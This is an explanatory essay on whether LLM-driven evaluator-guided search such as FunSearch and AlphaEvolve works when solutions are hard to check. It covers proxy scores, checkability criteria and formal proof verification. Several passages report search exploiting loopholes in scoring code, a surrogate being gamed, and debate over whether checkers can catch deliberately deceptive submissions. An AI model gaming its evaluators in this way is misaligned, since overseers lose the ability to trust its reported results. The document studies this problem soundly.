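# Does evaluator-guided search work on problems whose solutions cannot be checked cheaply?

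## How evaluator-guided search works and what is in dispute

In evaluator-guided search, a large language model proposes solutions, an *evaluator* scores each one, and the model uses the best of them to generate its next proposals. Any program or procedure that returns a score can serve as the evaluator. The solutions are usually computer programs, or things that a program can construct. Researchers have developed programs in roughly this way for decades, using a method called genetic programming, but they had to write the rules for changing a program themselves. A language model trained on code can suggest changes that a programmer might have thought of, which made the method much stronger.

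Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points on a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The evaluator was a few lines of code that checked for three points in a line and, if there were none, returned the number of points. FunSearch's successor is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues applied to more than 50 open mathematical problems and to Google's own computing systems, including the code that trains its AI models (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It matched the best known construction in about 75% of the mathematical cases and beat it in about 20%. A larger study, *Mathematical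 exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), followed.

In those mathematical problems, a computer can score a solution quickly and reliably. But a chemist has to make a compound to find out whether it works, and nobody has a formula for whether an idea about AI safety is good. People disagree about whether evaluator-guided search also works on problems like these, partly because they interpret the question differently.

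### One cycle of the loop

The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, with markers around the parts open to change, and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers, higher being better. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from a database of programs that it has already scored, plus a few others to serve as inspiration. The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, because a search that only ever copied the current leader would soon get stuck.
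2. It builds a prompt out of these programs, their scores, a description of the task and any background that the user has supplied. In the example the prompt contains an earlier classifier with an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one with 86.2%.
3. A language model returns an edit: some exact lines of the parent to find, and new lines to put in their place. Here the edit doubled the network's three blocks to six and added a penalty on large weights during training. AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for the occasional better suggestion.
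4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the resulting child program through the evaluation function. Small, easy tests can come first, so that a broken program fails cheaply.
5. A promising child enters the database with its scores and may become a parent in a later cycle.

*Hill-climbing* means repeatedly changing a solution and keeping the changes that raise its score. AlphaEvolve's database lets it run many climbs side by side. The climbing improves the results. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time, so that no proposal could build on an earlier one, the results got clearly worse on both problems they tried.

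FunSearch ran the same cycle on a smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite a file of several hundred lines in any language. A FunSearch evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single proposal if the work runs in parallel. FunSearch maximised one score, and AlphaEvolve can maximise several. Using several scores often helped even when the user cared about only one, perhaps because programs that excel at different things give the model more varied examples.

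The most important change for harder-to-check problems is the drop in the number of proposals. FunSearch drew about a million samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Almost the only checks that can be run a million times are computational. Most laboratories couldn't run even a few thousand by hand, but an automated laboratory might.

Besides a fast evaluator, the loop needs a score that registers partial improvement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch worked best with such a score, and they put the writing of mathematical proofs outside its scope for that reason. Checking a finished proof gives only a yes or a no, so when every attempt fails, the search has no basis for favoring one over another.

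### The matrix result: a score that is the thing wanted

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of 16 numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of one number by another, four for each entry of the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. The saving compounds on large matrices, because the method can be applied repeatedly by splitting them into blocks, and those blocks into smaller blocks.

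Why can a computer check such a method exactly? One corner of Strassen's is enough to see it. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out all seven of his products, and two of them are

ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

where the a's and b's are the entries of the two matrices. Add them, and the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. What remains is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is by definition the top right entry of the answer. The cancellation happens in the symbols, so it holds for every possible choice of numbers, and nobody has to try the method on sample matrices and hope that the samples were typical.

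A 4×4 method has the same form with more terms. As Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets it out, a method with r multiplications must satisfy

AB = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + … + Lᵣ(A)·Rᵣ(B)·Pᵣ for all A and B.

Each L is a weighted sum of the entries of A, each R is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and each P is a table of 16 weights that spreads the resulting product over the answer. Each term uses one multiplication, so the number of terms is the number of multiplications. Checking a method means multiplying everything out and comparing the two sides. A, B and the answer have 16 entries each, which gives 4,096 combinations. The weights must combine to exactly 1 for 64 of these combinations and exactly 0 for the rest. An ordinary computer can check this almost instantly. The remaining risk is numerical error, which AlphaEvolve's evaluator excluded by rounding every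 weight to a nearby whole or half number before the check.

This is an *exact evaluator*, meaning that its score is by definition what the search is meant to optimize. Any method that passes the check multiplies matrices correctly.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard numerical optimiser and reached the successful version after 15 edits. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the lowest multiplication count that any run reached and the share of runs that reached it. The share is used only to guide the search, since many versions can be stuck at the same count while some of them are much closer to improving on it. If the share sometimes steered the search in a poor direction, that would only waste computing time, because the final method still has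 to pass the exact check.

Dumas and colleagues later converted the method into an equivalent one that uses only ordinary fractions. They also note that a similar result had been announced before AlphaEvolve's, which affects who gets credit but not the mathematics. Epoch AI gives 48 as the best known count and lists 47 as an open problem, except in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where an earlier DeepMind system reached 47.

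### The scheduling result: a score that stands in for something else

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns incoming computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory while some of its processors sit idle can take no more jobs, and the idle part goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the available machines for each job, and the rule it found is short. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would take up, and m the share of its free memory. Then

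priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and, other objectives aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest priority. The last two terms are smallest when c equals m, so the rule tends to send a job where it will use up both resources at the same rate.

Google wanted less waste in its real data centres. This was the *true target*, meaning what the people running the search want, whether or not anything measures it. Testing every proposed rule on live data centres would have been reckless, so a simulator scored the rules on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. The simulator is a *proxy evaluator*, which provides a score that takes fewer resources or is easier to obtain, used in place of the true target. Another kind of proxy is a *surrogate*, which is fitted to a limited number of real measurements. A *language-model judge* is a proxy that uses a language model as the evaluator.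 AlphaEvolve offers this option for qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity.

Proxies can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. *Noise* is random error, which averages out over repeated measurements. *Systematic error* favours certain solutions every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't remove it. If the simulator had underestimated how much memory large jobs need, it would have overrated every rule that packs large jobs tightly, and the search would have converged on those rules because it selects only for high scores. Raising the score without improving the true target is called *gaming the score*, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

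The AlphaEvolve team checked the winning rule twice. They first ran it on recent workloads that the search had never seen. This *held-out test* catches a rule that only fits the quirks of the records used in the search. The test presumably ran in the same simulator, in which case it could not catch a mistake in the simulator itself. The second check, measurement after deployment, could. Novikov and colleagues report that these measurements agreed with the simulator and that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's whole fleet. The rule had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

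So a search on a proxy can produce something that works in practice, but the conditions here were unusually favorable. The simulator used real records, and Google could measure the true target directly once the rule was live. The rule also ranked only machines that Borg had already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not assign a job to a machine unable to run it. This is also a single case, which Google chose to publish.

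### Where the builders drew the line

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's reliance on an automatic score its main limitation, because it "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". They give the example of the natural sciences, where computers can simulate or automate only some experiments. They had not tuned AlphaEvolve for scoring by a language model, but they suggested a combination in which a model would give feedback on high-level ideas before the search moved on to code that a machine can run and score.

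Google DeepMind was more hopeful in its announcement the same week. It limits the method to solutions that a computer can verify automatically, and in the next sentence expects that the method could transform materials science and drug discovery. Both statements can be true only if somebody builds automatic scores for the relevant parts of those fields, since the system does not build them. When Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, still said that the customer must supply a starting program and a deterministic evaluator, meaning one that returns the same score for the same program every time.

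### Three questions in one

"Does it generalize?" can mean any of the following:

- The method: can the same loop run on a substitute score?
- The result: do solutions found under that score hold on the true target?
- The ability: does success on scored problems show that the models can do unscored work?

The answer to the question about the method is mostly yes, because the loop needs a number and works the same way wherever the number comes from. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote one customer, the Dutch retailer Coolblue, which wanted better stock levels and used forecast error as the score, with an extra penalty for predicting too little demand. After about 200 iterations, the error had fallen by more than 5%.

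People have to measure the target in each case to establish whether the result holds. Google did this for the scheduling rule. Coolblue's 5% is an improvement in forecasts, and finding out how much better the warehouse is stocked requires a separate measurement. The gap between score and target is wider in another customer report, from a laboratory at Old Dominion University that searched for programs to model how mortality rises with age. The search improved one model's score by 19%. The laboratory plans to connect the evolved programs to testable biological mechanisms but has not yet done so.

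The results of these searches are weak evidence for or against the ability of the models they use. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that the model inside FunSearch made little use of the problem's context, and they described it as a source of varied programs with the occasional interesting idea. A search keeps the best of thousands or millions of proposals. Someone working without an evaluator needs a model that can identify its own good ideas, and these searches don't test that ability because the evaluator makes the selection. AlphaEvolve does work better with stronger models, so the model's ability clearly has some effect. Today's models may also be good at plenty of work that nobody scores, but the evidence for that has to come from trials of such work.

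One of the two broad views in the debate is that checking is the bottleneck. On this view, models already produce more ideas than anyone can test, so a field with no way to tell good ideas from bad will gain little from search, however good the models become. The experience of AlphaEvolve's users lends this some support. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would steer the system toward valid solutions, even though they worked in mathematics, where exact checks are easier to find than in almost any other field.

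The other view is that proxies suffice, because nearly all valuable goals have some measurable proxy, and it only has to be good enough to pick out candidates worth a real test. The best examples for this view are in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year. They include a DNA-sequencing tool that makes 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, a power-grid model that finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases instead of 14%, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. These problems are far from pure mathematics, but a computer could still do the scoring in each, so they don't show how well the search works when a score requires a week of lab work or an expert's opinion.

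Both sides can accept that a search finds whatever its score favours. They disagree about how often people can build an easy-to-compute score that stays close to the true target as the search optimises thousands of proposals against it, and about how many real tests people can run at the end.

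## Judging how checkable a problem is

Problems differ widely, even within one field, in how closely a score can follow the true target and how many real tests can be run. It therefore makes more sense to judge each problem separately than to judge biology or alignment research as a whole. The best-known checklist, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, needs two additions before it can be used for evaluator-guided search.

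### Wei's five properties

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. Other tasks run the opposite way. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and would take years to test on the general population. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check:

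1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. Noise is low, so the result of a check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Scores are graded, so that solutions can be ranked and not just passed or failed.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei reasons that a neural network learns by making many small corrections, so fast, plentiful and accurate feedback allows more corrections and makes each one more useful. As an example of a problem with all five properties, Wei gives one that AlphaEvolve worked on, fitting 11 hexagons of side one into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A computer can check for overlaps almost instantly and rank solutions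 by the size of the outer hexagon.

As evidence, Wei points out that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. This sample is skewed because, as Wei also says, a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. The results show that AI does well where checking is easy, but not how much worse it does elsewhere, since hardly anyone built benchmarks for problems that are hard to check. No one has quantified checkability either, so "proportional" is best read loosely.

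The law is also about training. Search has a stricter requirement, because the check has to work on an answer that nobody has seen before. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that can be checked as they stand, which suit AlphaEvolve, from problems that can be checked only with extra information, such as an answer key. Competition mathematics is the second kind. Checking an answer is trivial with the key but almost as hard as solving the problem without it. Developers can train a model on thousands of such problems because they already have the answers, but nobody has the answer to an open problem, so a type of problem can be excellent for training and useless for search.

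### Two properties the list lacks

Wei's fourth property does not separate noise from systematic error. A check can give a solution the same score every time and still overrate it. The checklist therefore needs a sixth property, that the score matches the true target, meaning that among the solutions people would ordinarily propose, those with higher scores are better. It also needs a seventh, that the score resists gaming, meaning that this match holds even when a search optimizes for high scores.

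A score can have the sixth property without the seventh. For example, in *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a surrogate to variants close to natural green fluorescent protein and let a search use it to look for brighter ones. The surrogate may well have been accurate near the natural protein, but as the search moved away from the variants in the training data, the surrogate's score climbed to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

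The two properties also need different tests. We can test the match by scoring existing solutions whose real quality is known and checking whether the score ranks them in the same order. This is weak evidence about gaming, because nobody optimised those solutions against the score. Testing for gaming requires running the search for a while and then measuring the real quality of the winners.

### What a month of checking buys

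Checking speed is the easiest property to quantify. Liu and colleagues list how long it takes to check a solution to each of several problems. Dividing 30 days by each time gives the number of checks a month-long search could run one after another.

| One check | Time | Checks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices | 0.7 milliseconds | 3.7 billion |
| Confirm a kissing-number arrangement of 593 points | 0.62 seconds | 4.2 million |
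| Simulate light in a small optical cavity | 10 hours | 72 |
| Simulate five seconds of traffic on a network of 6,144 machines | 11–27 hours | 26–65 |
| Charge and discharge a real battery cell 100 times | 4 days | 7 |

The kissing-number problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The 593 points are the positions of the balls in an 11-dimensional arrangement that AlphaEvolve found.

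AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals. At four days each, even 1,000 battery tests would take about 11 years on a single test channel, the equipment that cycles one cell. A laboratory with 143 channels could finish them within 30 days, which may be feasible. But more channels don't fully make up for a slow test, because each round of proposals depends on the results of the previous one, which limits any laboratory to seven rounds a month. AlphaEvolve reached its matrix result after 15 edits, each building on earlier ones, and 15 rounds of battery tests would take 60 days.

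The gap between billions and seven somewhat exaggerates the difference, though. Confirming a finished matrix method takes 0.7 milliseconds, but AlphaEvolve was evolving programs that look for such methods, and running one of those programs takes far longer. The slow rows are tests at full scale. Liu and colleagues used lighter simulations for their own system, Janus, which runs its slower tests only on candidates that a faster score has already picked out.

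Even the four-day battery test is a proxy for how long a cell lasts. The test runs 100 cycles, and at that rate a cell that survives 1,000 cycles would take about 40 days to wear out, so researchers predict the lifetime from the early cycles. The prediction is faster but less accurate than measuring the lifetime directly, and people who build evaluators for slow problems routinely face this trade-off.

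### What Google asks of a problem

Google Cloud sells access to AlphaEvolve and publishes guidance on which problems suit it. Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* tells customers to consider three things:

- Code has to be able to express the whole problem. Google rules out protein structures, genomics data, images and video, and recommends specialised models for them, such as AlphaFold for the life sciences.
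- The space of possible solutions has to be very large and irregular. If there are only a few well-defined design choices, or if the objective is linear or convex (roughly, a single smooth valley in which every downhill path leads to the bottom), the problem is "not a fit". For convex problems, Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* expects existing exact methods to do better.
- An evaluator has to be able to score a solution in a reasonable time, typically a few minutes.

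Nothing in Wei's list corresponds to the requirement that the search space be large and irregular. A problem can be perfectly checkable and still not need evaluator-guided search.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* sets stricter requirements for the score. A program must compute it without human help, so AlphaEvolve can't search on a problem if a person has to judge each solution. The evaluator must be deterministic, and its score must rise whenever the solution improves. Google recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes and saving slower tests for promising candidates.

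The time limit is only advice, and the software doesn't require customers to measure results in a particular place or way. Customers run the evaluator on their own equipment and send back the scores. That equipment can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). An automated laboratory instrument could in principle supply the scores too.

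Google's main defence against gaming is to test correctness separately from the score and reject any wrong or unworkable solution, however fast it is or however few resources it uses. Without this separate test, a search could raise its score by trading a little correctness for a lot of speed. The defence is only as reliable as the test of correctness.

Of the seven properties, these requirements cover speed and noise well. They do less about systematic error, because a deterministic simulator with a mistake in it returns the same wrong score every time. The requirement that the score rise with every real improvement amounts to the sixth property, and the customer has to find out whether it holds. Google accepts scores from simulators and from models fitted to data, so a problem can meet all the requirements and still have only a proxy evaluator.

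### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Excluding every problem that a person has to judge rules out a lot of research. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which helps sort out what is left. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do over what a research paper implies. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two.

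Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise a bus at once and agree with each other, so a score can be based on their judgments. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about fuzzy tasks that human judges get systematically wrong.

It also matters why a task is fuzzy. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described tasks where the truth "is out there somewhere" but people usually have only proxies for it, and added that such tasks might not have one correct answer. If the truth exists but is hard to find, the people running a search may still get a held-out test, even if it is late or expensive. If there is no single right answer, the problem fails the first item on the checklist, and no measurement can determine which answer is correct.

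Real projects mix crisp and fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into bad behaviour. Someone still has to decide which behaviours to look for, set up the situations and interpret what happens, even though the task looks crisp. Leike is more optimistic about making fuzzy work crisp. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) lists several areas of alignment research where progress can already be measured, and suggests that in other areas researchers could write a scoring guide, optimise against it and revise it until it became hard enough to game. The same post acknowledges that Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year, so the revising may not succeed. It makes sense to judge each stage of a project separately when deciding whether to use a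 search.

### Is checking easier than producing?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking a solution is not, as a general rule, easier than producing one. Many people believe it is, and if they are right, most problems should do reasonably well on the checklist, or could be made to. Wentworth traces their intuition to NP, a class in computer science that contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Some of these problems are widely believed to be very hard to solve, but that only shows that checking is easier than producing among problems chosen for being easy to check.

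Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running forever. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts. For example, a program could go through all possible proofs in arithmetic one by one and stop if it finds a contradiction. It would halt only if arithmetic is inconsistent, and if it ran for a year without finding a contradiction, we still wouldn't know whether it would ever halt.

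Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the person who asked for the program doesn't have to settle such a case. If the program is too hard to follow, he said, "I'm just going to send it back." He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that is barely over six inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

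Wentworth answered that this works only if the hard cases turn up by accident. Someone who wants to fool the checker will submit a program that looks fine but isn't, so the checker has to be right about every possible submission. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

Christiano thought that catching a meaningful share of the problems was enough for delegating work to AI. He also thought that flaws are usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, so AI systems could help by finding them, and he asked for counterexamples. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so the lack of known ones is weak evidence. He suggested looking at a contest for deliberately confusing code. Christiano had looked at some entries to a contest for malicious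 code that looks innocent, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. They never resolved the disagreement, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that most of their disagreement about AI came from different views of how easy checking generally is.

A search puts its evaluator in roughly the position that Wentworth describes, even without any intention to deceive, because solutions that the evaluator overrates accumulate among the survivors. Catching a meaningful share of the bad ones is therefore not enough. Suppose an evaluator catches 99% of the 5,000 flawed solutions that a search produces. Fifty get through, and if the flaw raises their scores, they are likely to become parents of the next round. The risk of getting caught may deter a human fraudster, but it doesn't deter a search, which loses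 only some computing time when a proposal is rejected.

The remedy in Christiano's reply still works wherever the evaluator can reject any solution it can't confirm. FunSearch faced the halting problem in practice, since any program that a language model writes might run forever, and it handled this with a time limit. The limit rejects some good programs that are merely slow, but it also rejects every program that would never finish. A surrogate has no such safeguard unless someone builds one. The surrogate for the fluorescent protein kept giving high scores to sequences far from anything in its training data. So Wentworth's warning is the right default for a search on a proxy. Rejecting solutions unlike the training data reduces the danger, but a flawed solution that resembles the training data can still pass.

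### Three problems graded

The three problems below are finding a larger kissing arrangement in 11 dimensions, making a fluorescent protein brighter, and choosing the AI safety research proposal most worth pursuing. The grades are judgment calls, except for the figures.

| Property | Kissing arrangement | Brighter protein | Best safety proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed right and wrong | Yes | Yes, given an agreed way to measure brightness | Weak |
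| Speed | 0.62 seconds | Slow, since someone has to make each protein | About 40 minutes of expert time for an opinion |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes, with enough equipment | Only as many as there are experts |
| Low noise | No noise | Some, and repeats help | High noise |
| Graded scores | Coarse | Yes | Yes, from 1 to 5 |
| Matches the true target | By definition | Well, if measured | Unknown |
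| Resists gaming | Yes, barring bugs | Surrogate: no. Measurement: mostly | Doubtful |

The kissing arrangement is the most checkable of these problems. All the balls are the same size, so the check only has to confirm that every two of them are far enough apart. With 593 balls there are 175,528 pairs, and the coordinates are whole numbers, so no overlap is missed through rounding. The weakness is the graded score, because an arrangement of 594 balls with one slight overlap is invalid even though it may be very close to a new record. The search can use the total overlap as a guide, as long as the final solution has to pass the exact check.

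For the protein, the grade depends on which evaluator the search uses. Measured brightness is a good score but slow to obtain. The surrogate is fast, but it led the search in the wrong direction in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. With either evaluator, the problem would be unsuitable under Google's guidance if it depends on the protein's structure. A biologist may also want something other than brightness in a test, such as a protein that glows reliably inside a living cell. A reasonable plan would be to choose candidates with the surrogate and send small batches to the laboratory, provided that the laboratory can test enough of them to detect when the surrogate has gone wrong.

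The safety proposals do badly on these properties, starting with the first. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model, with four researchers reading each. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, but only for judgments in which they reported strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. The *TASTE* benchmark could leave out the other comparisons, but a search has to score every proposal the model makes.

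Expert scoring also takes a lot of time. Each of the four researchers spent 90 minutes scoring a batch of 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, which comes to about 40 minutes of their combined time per proposal. At that rate, 1,000 proposals would take about 670 hours. On this evidence, language models can't yet replace the experts. The best model tested, Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance.

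An expert's preference is also only a forecast of whether the research would make future AI systems safer. Finding out would require carrying out the research and seeing how those systems behave. For some alignment questions, even that is not an option. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment research may lack tasks whose outcomes are safe to use as feedback. Nobody can responsibly release a powerful system that might be dangerous just to see whether a safety method worked. Once researchers have chosen a proposal, however, some of the remaining work is much easier to check. They can test whether the code for its experiment runs correctly, and they could reasonably use a search to make that code faster.

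## Turning a problem without a score into one with a score

People can sometimes replace a problem that does poorly on the checklist with a related one that a computer can score. If this is possible in most fields, evaluator-guided search will apply to more and more problems. Mathematics is the best place to test the idea. Open questions in mathematics are often about whether something holds for every number or every shape, which gives a program nothing to measure. Yet mathematicians have turned dozens of these questions into scored searches, and in 2026 computers checked complete proofs of some of the most famous conjectures.

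### From a question to a score

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which includes many worked examples of giving a problem a score. One of the simplest concerns difference bases. A difference basis for the numbers 1 to n is a set of whole numbers in which each of 1 to n appears as the difference between two members. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for 1 to 6, because 1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, 4 − 0 = 4, 6 − 1 = 5 and 6 − 0 = 6. The problem is to find how small such sets can be as n grows without limit.

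Mathematicians have proved that the squared size of the smallest set for n, divided by n, approaches a limit as n grows and never falls below it. Any single difference basis therefore gives an upper bound on the limit, so the search can look for one good set without having to test infinitely many values of n. The set's score is its size squared divided by n, and lower is better. The four-member set above scores 4²/6, or about 2.667. The record before AlphaEvolve was a set of 128 numbers covering 1 to 6,166, which scores 2.6571.

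This conversion covers only half of the original question, because examples cannot prove that the limit is at least some number. That requires an argument about all possible sets. The best lower bound so far is 2.4345. The kissing problem has the same limitation. AlphaEvolve could look for arrangements of more than 592 balls in 11 dimensions, but Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use it to improve the proven upper bound of 868.

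The score also has to improve as a candidate gets closer to a solution. For the kissing problem, Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of balls, each of radius 1, and measured their total overlap by adding a penalty of 2 − d for every pair whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart. A total of zero means the arrangement is valid. Because computers round numbers, the team accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. On a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better and faster than a count of touching cylinders would have.

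As with the matrix method, AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for a construction. Each program ran for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore lead to millions of tested candidates, as long as each candidate could be scored quickly.

### What happened on the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. The improvements range from substantial to barely visible:

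| Problem | Better is | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Lowest peak of a function combined with itself | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| How closely such a combination can resemble a flat block | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

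On the flat-block problem, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962. Two other researchers then got 0.901564 with a standard optimisation method, and AlphaEvolve found that kind of method too when the team ran it for longer.

Several results depended on hints. AlphaEvolve beat the old record for difference bases only after the team showed it code for a known family of such sets. On a problem about sets of points in a finite grid, it fell short of the best known construction until the team told it what size was possible, though not how to reach it. On a problem where the goal is to make thin triangles overlap as much as possible, it beat the known construction for particular numbers of triangles. But when the team wanted one simple rule for any number of triangles, its rules did worse than the known one on large cases until the prompt suggested the known rule as a starting point.

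The search also found loopholes in the scoring code. In the first problem the team tried, the score required the area under a curve, which the program estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve kept producing highly irregular functions for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. On related problems, the team therefore allowed only step functions, which stay constant over each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The area under a step function is a simple sum, so the program could calculate it exactly. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved on every earlier record on those problems.

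Other loopholes arose where a condition had to hold everywhere but the code tested it only at selected points. For one problem, the team built two evaluators, a fast one that rounded its numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. The mathematical definition was exact in all of these cases, but the program sometimes only approximated it. The team could close the gaps by restricting the candidates or using more careful arithmetic, because they could always work out the right answer and see where the program differed from it.

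Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems where progress needs a deep new insight.

### Making whole proofs checkable

A construction that works in every case tested may still fail in the next one. Ruling that out requires a proof that it always works, and somebody has to check the proof. Human referees can take months to check a long proof, and language models produce many plausible but wrong ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind sweep of the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct".

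Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs automatically. A mathematician writes both the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules and a few basic axioms. A mathematician can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean reports it. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems, so a new proof can use results that others have already checked.

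The 67-problem study includes an early example of the whole chain, from construction to formal proof. AlphaEvolve found a construction for a three-dimensional problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof rewrote that proof in Lean. The four-dimensional proof used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the team checked it by hand.

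That limit moved quickly. In early 2026, a system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the sphere-packing proofs that had won a Fields Medal, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

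- The Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the Mathlib statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of those checkers needed less than 28 minutes. Software did nearly all the work, but human experts had to confirm that the statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

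The difficulty that made proofs unsuitable for FunSearch remains when they are written in Lean. Lean can check everything in an unfinished proof except the gaps, but it doesn't measure how hard a gap is to fill. A proof with one gap left may be nearly done, or the gap may contain the entire problem.

### Which results came from search

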